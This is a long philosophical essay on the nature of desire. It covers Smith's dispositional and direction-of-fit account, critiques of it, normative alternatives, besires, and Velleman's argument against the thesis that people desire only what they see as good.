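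If the fault lies in either of the first two steps, desires can be attitudes towards propositions, as Platts and Smith suppose, and the mistake is to infer a desire's content directly from the words that report it. The handout *On Reporting Attitudes* similarly attributes several puzzles about attitude reports to confusing theories of attitudes with theories of reports. Brewer's examples of wanting a thing seem similar. "I want milk" doesn't mention that the milk should be fresh or that the speaker wants to drink it, but a listener usually infers both. Russell's birds and Thagard's rats are different, because the doubt is whether the animal's state has a propositional content that a report could leave out.

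A fault in the last step would be more serious for the theory of desire. The content of Millie's desire would be that she drinks milk, but she could drink milk without satisfying it. Her desire would still be an attitude towards a proposition, but the proposition would no longer determine what satisfies it. A belief could then be true in circumstances that would not satisfy a desire with the same content, so direction of fit would not be the only difference between them.

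Trina's case gives some reason to put the fault earlier. She wants a tree planted because she wants the statue out of sight and believes that a *tall* tree would hide it. She knows that a bonsai wouldn't. On Velleman's account of how a desire and a belief combine, the new desire takes its content from the belief, so it is a desire that someone plant a tall tree. That content excludes a bonsai, and only her words, "I want a tree planted", leave out the height.

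## Smith's account of desire as a disposition to act

Trina wants someone to plant a tall tree in her backyard by the end of the day. If a gardener had promised to do it, she might also believe that someone would, and her belief would have the same content as her desire. To explain how two such states differ, philosophers often quote a passage from *Ways of Meaning* (1979), where Platts says that beliefs should change to fit the world and that the world, "crudely", should change to fit our desires. Platts adds that falsity is a decisive failing in a belief, but that a mismatch with the world is not in itself a failing in a desire or a reason to discard it.

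Platts became a standard source for this view, but Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, point out that he does not endorse it. According to Frost, Platts worried that all desires involve elements of belief, in which case no desire would have only one direction of fit. Smith (1989) lists him among the moral realists who hold that a cognitive state, such as a belief, can be enough to motivate action. So Platts and Smith agree that a desire is an attitude towards a proposition, but disagree about whether every action requires a desire.

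### From "should" to "tends to"

Smith wanted to explain direction of fit without using the word "should". As Law (2007), in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, explains, Smith planned to use his account in an analysis of normative judgements, which would have been circular if the account had relied on normative notions. In *The Moral Problem* Smith therefore describes how beliefs and desires tend to behave. Roughly, and in part:

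- A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*.
- A desire that *p* tends to endure when the person has such a perception, and it disposes her to bring it about that *p*.

Suppose a man believes that there is beer in the fridge. When he opens the door and sees an empty shelf, he tends to stop believing it. If instead he wants there to be beer in the fridge, he tends to keep wanting it when he sees the empty shelf, and he is disposed to go out and buy some.

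A disposition of this kind need not involve any feeling, so Smith's account allows that a father can want his children to do well even while he is thinking about something else. It also need not involve an inner push, so Smith can join Platts in denying that desires are active powers. A disposition is only a fact about what someone would do in certain circumstances, and it no more pushes them to act than solubility pushes sugar to dissolve.

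Without the idea that desires push us to act, however, it is harder to say that desires are active and beliefs are not. If the man learns that the shop is shut, his new belief changes what he is disposed to do as much as a new desire would. A Humean must therefore say what kind of contribution a desire makes to action that a belief cannot.

### The argument from goals

Smith holds that a desire gives a person a goal, and he uses this idea to argue that every motivating reason includes a desire. A motivating reason explains why someone acts, while a normative reason counts in favour of acting. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the difference with a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that, unknown to him, contains petrol. The man has a motivating reason to drink but no normative reason.

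Smith's principle about motivating reasons, which Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, quotes and criticises, comes to this:

A person has a motivating reason to φ if and only if, for some ψ, she desires to ψ and has a suitably related belief that she would ψ if she were to φ.

In Williams's example, φ is drinking from the glass and ψ is drinking a gin and tonic. Smith argues for the desire in the principle as follows:

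1. To have a motivating reason is, in part, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, in part, to have a desire.

*Reason and Desire* (Smith 1988) briefly repeats the argument of *The Humean Theory of Motivation* and explains how little it rules out. Someone who believes that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, will come to believe that *q* if she is rational. Her first two beliefs explain the third, but nobody would call them her motives for it. Suppose, as some followers of Kant do, that reason requires people to help others get what they want. A rational person who believes that she can help a stranger would then come to want to help him. Her belief would explain her desire without being a motive, because it doesn't give her a goal. Smith therefore concludes that a desire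 is present whenever someone acts for a reason, but leaves open whether reasoning alone could have produced that desire.

The first step may seem doubtful because people do things they have no desire to do. The philosopher G. F. Schueler gives the example of going to a meeting that he knows will be boring. He has no "proper" desire to go, meaning no craving or urge. But if he goes of his own free will, even out of duty, he must want to go in a less demanding sense, which Schueler calls having a pro-attitude. Proctor also doubts that every action aims at bringing about some end state. Smith can answer that the goal may be the action itself, such as attending the meeting or doing one's duty.

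This answer saves the first step by counting anything a person acts for as a goal, but "desire" in the conclusion must then be equally broad. Davidson's list of pro-attitudes includes moral views, aesthetic principles and social conventions as well as urges. Proctor accepts that people always have a pro-attitude towards what they do intentionally, but thinks this does not support the Humean theory, because a moral judgement could itself be a pro-attitude. To exclude that possibility, Smith must show that a belief can never be a state that the world must fit, and he relies on his account of direction of fit to do so.

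### Stubborn beliefs and fickle desires

Sobel and Copp describe beliefs that lack the tendency Smith attributes to beliefs, which is to give way to contrary appearances. Fred remains sure that it will not rain even though he sees enormous black clouds approaching and admits that it looks like rain. Nicole believes that God exists and concedes that the evil in the world makes it look as if God does not. If only states that tend to give way to contrary appearances are beliefs, then Fred and Nicole merely *wish* that their claims were true, which is absurd. Jim's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is even more secure, because he will not let any appearance shake it.

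Some desires also disappear when Smith's account implies they should last. Sue says she wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but she always stops supporting a team when it starts to lose. It would be odd to conclude that she never wanted them to win and only believed they would. Frost gives the simpler example of a man who wants his car to be red *now*. When he sees that it isn't, he realizes he can't have what he wants, and the desire tends to go away. He may then want the car to be red soon, but that is a different desire. Law adds a case from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health higher than Indian men did, although it was no better. Sen suggests that the women had become content with poor health because they knew they were less likely to get care.

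Sen's case is less clear than the other two, because the women may have still wanted better health and lowered only the standard by which they rated it. Sue's case is harder to explain away. Smith had suggested that some awkward desires can be seen in how people bet, since a person who wants *p* will be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with *p* as the prize. But Sue wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, and nobody can award that as a prize.

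A better defence of Smith relies on the word "tends". Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if a particular lump fails to dissolve because the water is already saturated. Perhaps Fred's belief is likewise disposed to give way, but his confidence prevents it. Law rejects this defence because of the Müller-Lyer illusion. A lecturer draws two parallel lines on the board, measures them and finds that they are equal. He then adds the arrowheads, which make one line look longer to him. He still believes that the lines are equal, and Law sees no reason to say that this belief has any tendency to disappear.

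Smith could reply that the lecturer would change his mind if he began to distrust his ruler. He probably would, which suggests that his belief is disposed to give way to appearances, but only to those *he thinks he can trust*. Thinking that an appearance is trustworthy is already a belief. Jim's arithmetic is a problem even for this version, because a perception with the content that 2 + 2 is not 4 seems impossible. Smith would have to allow for other kinds of evidence, such as a proof.

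### The perception that not-*p*

The lecturer's case leads to a dilemma that Sobel and Copp consider the main problem for Smith's account. Smith distinguishes a belief from a desire by how each responds to a "perception with the content that not-*p*". If having this perception involves believing that not-*p*, the account explains belief in terms of belief. If the perception is only an appearance, people can dismiss it, and the account gives the wrong results.

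Smith chose his words to avoid the first problem. If someone perceives *that* the road is wet, she believes that it is wet. But she can have a perception with the *content* that the road is wet and think it an illusion. Experienced drivers do this on hot days, when the dry road ahead seems to have puddles on it, and they have no tendency at all to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith's wording therefore leads to the second problem.

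Sobel and Copp try two repairs. The first counts only perceptions that the person takes as evidence that not-*p*, but taking something as evidence is a kind of belief. The second allows the new state to be of any kind, as long as its content is that not-*p*. A belief that *p* would tend to give way to a belief that not-*p*, while a desire that *p* would survive this belief and could also survive a conflicting desire. This works if beliefs and desires are the only states. However, a new desire not to visit Paris tends to end an *intention* to visit, and a settled contentment with not having seen Paris tends to end the *desire* to see it.

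How serious the circularity is depends on what Smith was trying to do. The philosopher Lloyd Humberstone did not read him as analyzing the concept of belief, and on that reading the circularity would matter little. Sobel and Copp disagree, because Smith presents his account as an answer to the question "What is a desire?"

Even an analysis can be circular in this way without failing if it defines several states together. The rules of chess, for example, define the king and check together, and neither definition comes first. Similarly, a functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, can define belief, desire and perception by their places in one network. Sobel and Copp leave room for this approach, and they expect a successful version to distinguish belief from desire by many broad differences, including their roles in inference, rather than by direction of fit alone.

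That would save the idea that a desire is a functional state. But Smith relied on one simple contrast to argue that no belief could give a person a goal, and a long list of differences between typical beliefs and typical desires does not establish that conclusion.

### The double fault and the unwilling patient

The second half of Smith's definition, that a desire disposes a person to bring about what she wants, also needs more detail. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that he is about to double-fault (miss two serves in a row). The belief makes him nervous, and his nervousness causes him to double-fault. His belief that *p* has disposed him to do something that makes *p* true, although he very much wants not to. Frost mentions other beliefs that can help to make themselves true, such as the belief that one is a failure or that a relationship isn't working.

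The obvious repair is that a desire that *p* disposes a person to do what she *believes* will bring about *p*. The player doesn't serve into the net as a way of double-faulting, and if he learned of a surer way to double-fault he would not use it, whereas a player who wanted to lose the match would. This repair makes the definition of desire depend on belief, so it suits a functionalist who defines the two together better than someone who wants to define each separately.

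Other critics think that a person can have a desire without being disposed to act on it. Swartzer discusses two patients with clinical depression who say that they want to do things but have no motivation to do them. A Humean can reply that their desires do motivate them, but so weakly that they don't notice, or that depression stops the motivation from having any effect. Smith has independent grounds for saying that people can be wrong about their own desires, as in his example of John and the newspaper stand with the mirrors.

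But if a Humean may postulate undetectable motivation whenever a patient reports none, no report could count against the theory. In John's case, removing the mirrors provided a test. We could test the patients similarly by seeing whether they act as soon as some small obstacle disappears, for example when a friend offers to drive them. Patients who then act were probably disposed to act all along. But if they don't act however easy it becomes, little except the theory supports the claim that they have a hidden disposition.

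### States with both directions of fit

To show that beliefs cannot give people goals, Smith argues that no state could have both directions of fit. Such a state, which philosophers call a "besire", would have to tend both to disappear and to endure when the person has a perception that not-*p*. Smith calls the idea "just plain incoherent".

Frost finds a gap in this argument by separating the dispositions that Smith mentions:

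- (a) to go out of existence when the person has a perception that not-*p*;
- (b) to endure when the person has such a perception;
- (c) to dispose the person to bring it about that *p*.

On Smith's account, a belief that p tends to disappear when the subject perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the subject to bring it about that p. No state can tend both to disappear and to endure when the subject has that perception, but Smith does not show that a state that tends to disappear could not also dispose the subject to bring it about that p. Such a state need not disappear before it can lead to action, because people often distrust appearances for a while, and a belief can last long enough to affect what they do. Stampe's tennis player, who believes that he is about to double-fault, is in a state of this kind. He would stop believing it if he saw his serve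 land in, but until then the belief disposes him to double-fault.

Bromwich, who defends the possibility of besires, gives an example in which the two dispositions concern different propositions. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would stop believing it if she found a decisive reason to think it false. While she has the belief, it disposes her to be faithful and to disapprove of adulterers. It does not dispose her to *make* adultery wrong, so it does not have to endure when she has evidence that adultery isn't wrong. Margaret Little had earlier proposed that one state might have two contents, each with its own direction of fit.

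A Humean will say that the belief leads to faithfulness only in someone who also wants to avoid doing wrong. That may be so, but it is the conclusion Smith was trying to prove. His charge of incoherence doesn't support it, because a state that disappears in one circumstance and motivates in another is coherent.

Law argues that a single state with a single content can have both directions of fit if different norms apply to it. Suppose someone offers you a vast sum of money to believe that pixies are marching along the nearest wall, and you succeed. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief, and the money gives you a reason to keep it. The two "oughts" don't contradict each other, because one concerns evidence and the other your interests.

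Law is right that the two norms can apply together, but the example does not quite give the belief both directions of fit. The money gives you a reason to *keep believing* that pixies are marching along the wall, but no reason to bring pixies there. If you wanted them there, you would have such a reason. A state that the world must fit should require some change in the world, so a reason to preserve the state is not enough. The example does refute the weaker claim that a state a person ought to give up cannot also be one she ought to keep.

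One can also reply to the defenders of besires by accepting that some beliefs have both directions of fit but denying that this matters. *Motivational cognitivism and the argument from direction of fit* argues this about moral beliefs, claiming that only the dominant direction of fit determines what kind of attitude a state is and what it does. The reply depends on how one decides which direction is dominant. If the test is whether the state mainly tracks evidence or mainly produces action, a conviction that reliably does both will be hard to classify.

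### Whether one idea of fit can support the whole argument

The philosopher Mary Clayton Coleman argues that the basic weakness in Smith's defence is that no single conception of direction of fit meets the needs of every stage of his argument. Smith's wording gives this charge some support. In *Reason and Desire*, he writes that when the world does not fit a state that gives someone a goal, this is "ground for changing the world, not for changing the state". "Ground" is a normative word, like Platts's "should", but Smith's official definition mentions only tendencies.

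Each reading suits a different part of the argument. Suppose a woman's goal is to run a marathon. The normative reading makes it easy to see why her goal is a state that the world must fit: if she cannot yet run that far, she has grounds for training, not for pretending that she already can. But a motivating reason has to explain what she does, and grounds for training don't explain why she trains unless she is also disposed to act on them.

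On the dispositional reading, her state does explain her training. The difficulty is then with the third step, because Smith has not shown that only desires can dispose people in this way. He could make that step true by defining a desire as any state that gives a person a goal. The argument would then use one conception of fit throughout and would be valid. But if a moral belief disposed people to act, it would also count as a desire, and an opponent of Hume could accept that conclusion without changing their view.

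*Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation (1987)*, an early reply to Smith in the journal *Mind*, makes a similar point. It praises his article for clarifying the debate but argues that it misses the central issue and gives no argument that would settle it in the Humeans' favour. If "desire" covers every state that gives a person a goal, both sides can agree that action requires desire. They still disagree about whether such a state can also be a belief, or can follow from a belief without another desire.

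### Norms in place of tendencies

Several philosophers have responded to the counterexamples by restoring the "should" that Smith removed. Nick Zangwill (1998) proposes that belief and desire each have a "rational essence". On his account, a state with the content *p* is a belief only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make the state rational, and a desire only if the state would, by itself, make it rational to intend to bring about *p*. Fred's belief that it won't rain fits this account even if he ignores the clouds, because seeing a clear sky would make the belief rational.

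Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, also distinguishes beliefs from desires by their normative relations. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes his definition of desire, which in slightly simpler words is this:

A mental state with the content that *p* is a desire that *p* if and only if, when *p* is not the case, the state gives the person a subjective reason to make *p* the case.

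A subjective reason is, roughly, a reason someone has in light of how she takes things to be. A fickle desire like Sue's is not a counterexample to the definition, because Gregory does not require desires to last. Sue has a subjective reason to cheer on the 49ers while she wants them to win, and she loses it when the desire disappears. Stampe's player is not a counterexample either, because believing that he will double-fault gives him no reason to do so.

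Some desires are still hard for Gregory's definition to handle. A farmer who wants it to rain cannot make it rain, and it is strange to say that he has a reason to. The definition probably has to mean that if some action would bring rain, he would have a reason to do it. Smith's account needs the same qualification, since the farmer is disposed to make it rain only in the sense that he would if he thought he knew how.

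Writing before Gregory, Sobel and Copp object to normative accounts in general. They divide these accounts into two kinds. The first relates beliefs and desires to the world, for example by saying that people ought to hold a belief only if it is true. But a desire can be satisfied just as a belief can be true, so the theorist has to explain how truth differs from satisfaction without assuming the difference between belief and desire. The second kind, which includes Zangwill's, relates beliefs and desires to other mental states, and the problem about perception returns. A driver's experience of a puddle on a hot road does not make it rational for her to believe that there is one. Zangwill might answer that it would if she had no reason to distrust it, but he would then be relying on her other beliefs.

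Sobel and Copp's more basic objection is that some non-normative difference between belief and desire must explain why different norms apply to them. Murder is wrong because of other facts about it, and its wrongness is not what makes it different from other killings. In the same way, they think, beliefs ought to track the world because they are states that *can* track it. Zangwill and Gregory can reply that norms make some things what they are. For example, moving a piece of wood counts as a chess move only because of the rules. Brandom would say something similar about the commitment that replaces belief in his theory. But this reply assumes that belief and desire are more like chess moves than like murders. The dog that chased a cat to the wrong tree seems to have wanted something, though it's far from obvious that it had reasons.

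If Smith adopted a normative account, he could also no longer use desire to explain normative judgements without circularity. Such an account might not help the Humean theory either. According to *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited*, Humeans should adopt a normative interpretation because it would rescue the metaphor, but they may have to concede more than they want, since Kantians can accept it too. A Kantian thinks that recognising a duty gives a person a reason to act. On a definition like Gregory's, she can say that this recognition is a desire, or implies one, and still deny that it came from an earlier desire.

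### One relation with two directions

Frost's objection to treating belief and desire as mirror images applies to normative theories in general. If one normative relation ran in both directions, the picture would be:

- for belief: Ought-to-fit ⟨mind, world⟩
- for desire: Ought-to-fit ⟨world, mind⟩

This picture is attractive because it would explain why there are only two basic kinds of thought, the theoretical and the practical, since two terms can come in only two orders. But it works only if "ought to fit" means the same in both lines, and Frost considers the possible meanings. It can't be a moral "ought", since people have desires that nobody should satisfy. It can't mean what would be good for the person, because a false belief might benefit her and still be mistaken. An appeal to what helps creatures survive fails for the same reason. If the "ought" concerns reasons or rationality,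 the theorist must already understand the difference between reasons for belief and reasons for action, which the theory was supposed to explain.

That leaves a bare standard of correctness, like the one by which a pianist plays a sonata correctly or incorrectly. Every belief is correct or incorrect by such a standard, but with a desire there may be nothing for the standard to apply to. Anscombe imagined a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He walks about and asks questions but never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be correct or incorrect.

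A theorist could restore the symmetry by letting any proposition be an object of desire, just as any proposition can be an object of belief. But then someone could desire that 2 + 2 = 4, which has nothing to do with action, and the point of distinguishing desire from belief was to explain what leads people to act. If the theorist instead restricts the objects of desire to propositions about what the desirer will do, the symmetry is lost again.

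Frost makes a good case against the mirror image, but it weakens Smith's account of desire less, because Smith had already given up the image in a footnote. There he recommends talking directly about patterns of dispositions, and says that by "direction of fit" he means the whole packages of dispositions that make up believing and desiring. But Frost observes that there are indefinitely many such packages. If there were exactly two opposite directions, a state that had one would thereby lack the other. Because Smith relies on packages instead, he has to show case by case that none combines enough of a belief's dispositions with enough of a desire's, and the argument from goals does not show this.

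### What Smith revised in 2024

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still holds, thirty years after *The Moral Problem*, that Hume was right about motivation. He takes a motivating reason to be an intrinsic desire, which is a desire for something for its own sake, paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. Many philosophers now say that people are motivated by considerations, such as the fact that someone needs help. Smith accepts this as an addition to his view because he thinks such considerations motivate people only through background desires and beliefs.

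He applies the theory even to infants, kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks, all of which act for motivating reasons, and perhaps to some insects. The most primitive intrinsic desires are presumably innate drives that connect with an animal's perceptions and its control of its movements. A shark has no normative reasons, since it cannot think of itself as open to criticism. Smith's account of animals differs greatly from Brandom's, on which they have beliefs only derivatively.

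Smith now describes an intrinsic desire that *p* as consisting of a disposition to act in ways the person believes will bring about *p* and a disposition to feel pleased when she imagines that *p*. A person can have one disposition without the other, and someone who is pleased at the thought of *p* but not disposed to bring it about is open to criticism for incoherence. This account fits the footnote about packages better than the original contrast did. It also allows for cases between having a desire and lacking one, which the original definition did not clearly allow.

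Smith gives up the argument that built a theory of value on these desires. In *The Moral Problem* he held that something is desirable if everyone whose desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire it, and he hoped to show that all such people would agree. He now tests this with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names allude to Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both reason excellently, and each considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up with the desires of a utilitarian and Shcanlon with those of a contractualist. Smith would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them had reasoned from bad premises, so he calls his original argument a failure.

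His replacement starts from what an agent is. Following the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, he says that for some kinds of thing, being a thing of that kind sets the standard for being a good one. A parasite lives off a host, so one parasite can be better than another *as a parasite* if it does this more successfully. An agent is a being that can know what the world is like and satisfy its desires in it, and Smith hopes to derive what agents have reason to do from what it takes to be a good agent. The difference between belief and desire matters even more to his theory than it did in 1994, because both are now part of the definition of an agent.

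In a footnote, Smith also endorses Thomson's suggestion that an intrinsic desire that *p* is correct if *p* is desirable, just as a belief that *p* is correct if *p* is true. In the passage from *Ways of Meaning*, a desire does not fail just because the world doesn't match it. If Thomson is right, a desire can still be mistaken because what the person wants isn't desirable, even if she gets it.

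## Velleman's account of desire and the dispute about the good

Thomson's suggestion allows that people may want things in which they see nothing good. An older thesis, the guise of the good, rules this out. It is the view that anyone who desires something, or acts for a reason, sees it as good in some way. Aristotle and Aquinas held versions of it, and Davidson gave it a modern form. Velleman thinks it describes only one kind of person, an earnest pursuer of value, and leaves out people who are silly, disaffected or satanic. He bases his argument against it on an account of what desire is.

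### Sage in the stew

The story of the man and his watch explains what causes him to look at it. But normative reasons also guide people. Such a reason guides a person when he acts because it counts in favour of the action, much as someone accepts a conclusion because good premises support it. This is hard to combine with the causal story, in which the contents of the man's attitudes don't favour looking at his watch.

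Some philosophers reply that a consideration counts in favour of an action only because it moves someone who has a suitable desire. As Velleman points out, this reverses the ordinary view, on which a reason moves people because it justifies the action. Davidson instead builds the justification into the desire. In his example, a cook adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve its taste. If the desire contributed only the proposition that the cook wants to be true, he would have to reason from these premises:

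- Adding sage to the stew will improve its taste.
- I improve the taste of the stew.

Nothing interesting follows from them. Davidson therefore replaces "I improve the taste of the stew" with "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew", and the cook can conclude that adding sage is desirable.

Velleman objects that young children want things long before they have the concept of desirability. Adults presumably teach them this concept by correcting desires they already have. Davidson may have noticed the problem, because he calls the sentence about desirability the natural *expression* of the cook's desire to improve the taste, not its content. But people can have desires they cannot express. If the cook never grasps the thought that improving the taste is desirable, that thought cannot guide him.

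Archer (2013), in *The Rational Significance of Desire*, replies that the theory need only cover people whom reasons can guide. Nobody accuses a baby of inconsistency, so its beliefs may differ in kind from an adult's, and the same could be true of its desires. This answers the counterexample, but it requires two kinds of desire to explain the same behaviour at different ages. A girl of two who wants milk and thinks there is some in the fridge will go to the fridge, and she will do the same when she is ten.

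### Regarding something as to be made true

Another version of the guise of the good locates the value in the attitude rather than in its content. Dennis Stampe holds that a belief represents its content as true, whereas a desire represents its content as something that would be good if it were true. On this view, a child who wants milk needs no concept of goodness, just as someone who believes that it is raining needs no concept of truth. The desire still seems able to justify what she does, because she regards having milk as good.

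On Velleman's account, to desire *p* is to regard *p* as to be made true. He doesn't mind if people call this "regarding *p* as good", but he denies that it amounts to *judging* that *p* is good. Phrases like "treats it as good" often describe an attitude from the outside, just as we can say that a man treats his brother like dirt without meaning that he judges his brother to be dirt.

Velleman uses belief to show that the difference matters. Someone who believes *p* regards it as true, but so does someone who assumes *p* for the sake of argument or fantasises about it. A man who daydreams about having won the lottery pictures the win as something that has happened, not as something to bring about, yet he doesn't judge that he has won. So belief must involve more than regarding a proposition as true.

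For Velleman, the extra element is a constitutive aim, which a state must have in order to be the kind of state it is. Belief aims at truth. A believer tends to accept a proposition when the evidence supports it and to give it up when the evidence turns against it. She need not have this aim in mind, because her faculties may have evolved to serve it. She may also pursue it badly. Someone who settles questions by consulting scripture still has beliefs, as long as he does so to find out the truth.

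Desire has the same two layers, according to Velleman. The table sets out how he distinguishes it from related attitudes.

| Attitude | How the person regards *p* | What regulates the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | As true | Whether *p* seems to be true |
| Assumption | As true | Whether accepting *p* helps an argument or inquiry |
| Fantasy | As true | Whether *p* is exciting or consoling |
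| Desire | As to be made true | Whether *p* seems attainable |
| Wish | As to be made true | Not whether *p* seems attainable |

This also corrects the usual description of direction of fit, according to which either the attitude or the world is at fault when the two don't match. A mathematician may assume that there is a largest prime number in order to prove that there isn't one. Neither her assumption nor the world is at fault, but she still regards the proposition as true rather than as something to be made true.

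Truth is the constitutive aim of belief, and this explains why one belief can justify another. If a woman believes that the library is closed on Sundays and that today is Sunday, she is justified in believing that it is closed today. If she only imagined those two things, imagining them would not justify that belief. Her beliefs can justify the new one because they are her best attempt so far at the truth, which the new belief also aims at.

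A desire could justify an action in a similar way if it aimed to get right what is really to be brought about, but Velleman sees no sign that it does. He suggests that desire differs from wishing and hoping because it aims at the attainable, and an attitude that tracks what a person can get isn't a judgement about what is worth getting. So from the agent's own point of view, a desire can no more justify an action than a fantasy can justify a belief. In terms of Anscombe's shopping list, a list headed "Things to buy" may record what a household needs or what someone would buy after winning the lottery. Both lists have the same direction of fit, but only the list of household needs justifies a trip to the shop.

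The words "from the agent's own point of view" matter because Velleman agrees that *having* a desire often gives a person a reason. Archer describes a compulsive desire to wash one's hands for the sixth time. The person has a reason to wash them, since doing so would get rid of the compulsion. But the desire provides this reason only as bleeding provides a reason to go to hospital, by being a fact about the person. It doesn't make him aware of anything good about clean hands. People can also act on a desire without noticing that they have it, and then the fact that they have it isn't what guides them.

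### Whether people can want the impossible

Velleman hypothesizes that a person can desire only what seems to her a possible future outcome. She can wish for the impossible and hope for something that already seems true, but she can't desire either.

People say they want impossible things. Archer mentions desires to fly like a bird and to alter the past, which Tony Milligan calls "helpless". Velleman can call these wishes, and wishing does differ from desiring, since someone who wishes she could fly doesn't look for ways to do it. But the difference may lie in her beliefs. Suppose a man running for the last train learns that it has left. He wanted to catch it, and now he can only wish that he had. His belief has changed and he stops running, but his attitude to catching the train may be the same. If so, desire and wishing are one attitude accompanied by different beliefs, and don't need different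 aims.

Wanting what one already has raises separate problems. Lauria (2017), in *The "Guise of the Ought-to-Be"*, discusses the "death of desire" principle, on which a desire ends once the person takes it to be satisfied. If Sam says he wants to see Niagara Falls while standing in front of it, his companion will be puzzled. He may want to *go on* seeing the falls, but that is another desire. The principle seems to fit general desires less well. A woman who wants to treat other people with respect, and believes that she does, doesn't stop wanting to. One could say that she too wants only to go on as she is, but this seems a less natural description of her than of Sam.

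Desires about the past are harder for Velleman. A mother whose son drove home through a storm last night may want him to have arrived safely. Whatever happened to him has already happened, and nothing she does will affect it. But it would be strange to say that she merely wishes for his safe arrival, as if she thought it impossible. Her desire makes sense because she doesn't yet know whether he arrived safely, and her desire would end if he telephoned. The limit on desire in this case seems to depend on what a person takes to be settled rather than on what she takes to be attainable.

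These cases don't much weaken Velleman's main conclusion. He says in a note that such conditions describe ideal specimens of an attitude, which other instances need only resemble. Besides, even if every desire aimed at the attainable, it might also aim at the good. His argument therefore depends more on his evidence that desire does not aim at the good. The best evidence would be a desire for something the person thinks bad.

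### Satan and the broken crockery

In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan responds to his defeat by crying "Evil be thou my Good". On Velleman's reading, he resolves to desire evil while still believing it is evil. If he came to think that evil was good, he would be well-intentioned but confused, and no longer satanic.

Belief doesn't allow anything similar. Nobody can believe the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am", because its content makes it plainly false. Someone can assume it, perhaps to work out which shelves they could reach, but assumption doesn't aim at truth. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at truth, nobody could desire something under a description that presents it as bad.

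Anscombe had read the line differently. Her Satan, if asked what is good about evil, might answer that goodness is slavish and inglorious, and that he keeps his liberty by rejecting it. Velleman finds this Satan rather sappy, because he pursues evil only for liberty and glory, which he regards as goods. If evil turned out to be servile, Anscombe's Satan would lose interest in it, while Velleman's would still pursue it. Her reading shows that Milton's line doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that Velleman's Satan is impossible, and Velleman's argument requires only that he be possible. Velleman notes that his claim would stand even if human psychology happened to prevent people from having such desires.

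Archer defends the guise of the good against this example by comparing desire with perception. Measuring the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't stop them from looking unequal. Likewise, evil could *appear* good to Satan even though he knows it isn't. Perception is also a better model for desire than belief is. A person who believes both *p* and not-*p* is open to criticism, but a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to have one isn't irrational just for having both desires.

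This is a good account of many desires that people disown, including the smoker's, but it fits Satan less well. He wants evil *because* it is evil, rather than merely continuing to find it attractive despite knowing what it is. A corresponding illusion would have to make two lines look unequal because they looked equal.

Archer also asks why Satan doesn't cry "Evil be thou my Evil" if desire has no connection with the good. Velleman allows people to use "good" for whatever someone regards as to be made true, so he can answer that Satan's "Good", in that sense, is just his goal.

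Another of Archer's replies distinguishes a constitutive aim, which sets an attitude apart from others, from a normative aim, which only determines when the attitude is correct. Memory and perception, like belief, are correct only if their content is true, so truth can be the standard for belief without distinguishing it from other attitudes. Goodness might similarly be the standard for desire. This is close to the suggestion that Smith endorsed in 2024, and it allows Satan's desire to be incorrect. But others can assess a desire by this standard even if the desire isn't an attempt to meet it, and Velleman's argument about justification concerns the attempt.

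Archer still reaches a conclusion close to Velleman's. Lin has to choose between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream, so she flips a coin and buys chocolate. Nobody would call her irrational, although it would be irrational to *believe* that chocolate is better because a coin landed heads. Archer argues that the coin takes the place of a desire, and that since the coin gives her choice no rational support, neither would a desire. But the example depends on Lin having no preference. If she longed for vanilla, buying chocolate because of a coin would be much harder to understand, which suggests that her desire for vanilla would have given her some reason to choose it.

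One could agree with Velleman about desire and still hold that anyone who acts for a *reason* must think the action good. Velleman answers with the case of a man driven to despair by a profound disappointment. The man stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He smashes it because doing so seems utterly worthless, and he would avoid it if it seemed good, even just good for someone in despair. He isn't trying to feel better, since that strikes him as absurd too. His action nevertheless makes sense to him in light of his despair. Velleman concludes that the badness of an action can be a person's reason for doing it.

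A defender of the good may reply that smashing crockery is a fitting response to despair, and that fittingness is a kind of goodness. But if "good" covers everything that makes an action intelligible to the person who does it, the guise of the good is only the claim that people who act for reasons see some point in what they do, which Velleman accepts. The example is persuasive against the more interesting claim that they must see some value in what they do, because the man would stop if he saw any.

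### Platts on intelligible desires

Platts considers desire from the point of view of someone trying to understand another person. He takes from Anscombe the idea of a desirability characterisation, a description of what someone wants that lets others see what is desirable about it. The clearest cases involve needs. If a man wants a long holiday because he needs rest, and he recognises that need, there is nothing further to ask about why he wants it. Platts thinks that needs are objective, so the man can be wrong about his own, and others may be better placed to judge. He treats the desire as a response to something desirable, whereas on Velleman's account the object of a desire need only seem attainable.

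Platts makes two concessions that bring his view closer to ordinary life. One is that people may desire something before they can describe what attracts them to it. A visitor who joins in a foreign community's rituals, for example, may come to want to perform them before he can say what is desirable about them. Platts calls this position a halfway house, and he thinks many people are in it with respect to their own desires. A husband away from home may kiss a photograph of his wife before he goes to sleep, and someone who has stormed out of a quarrel may continue it alone. Both activities are familiar, but it is hard to say what is desirable about either.

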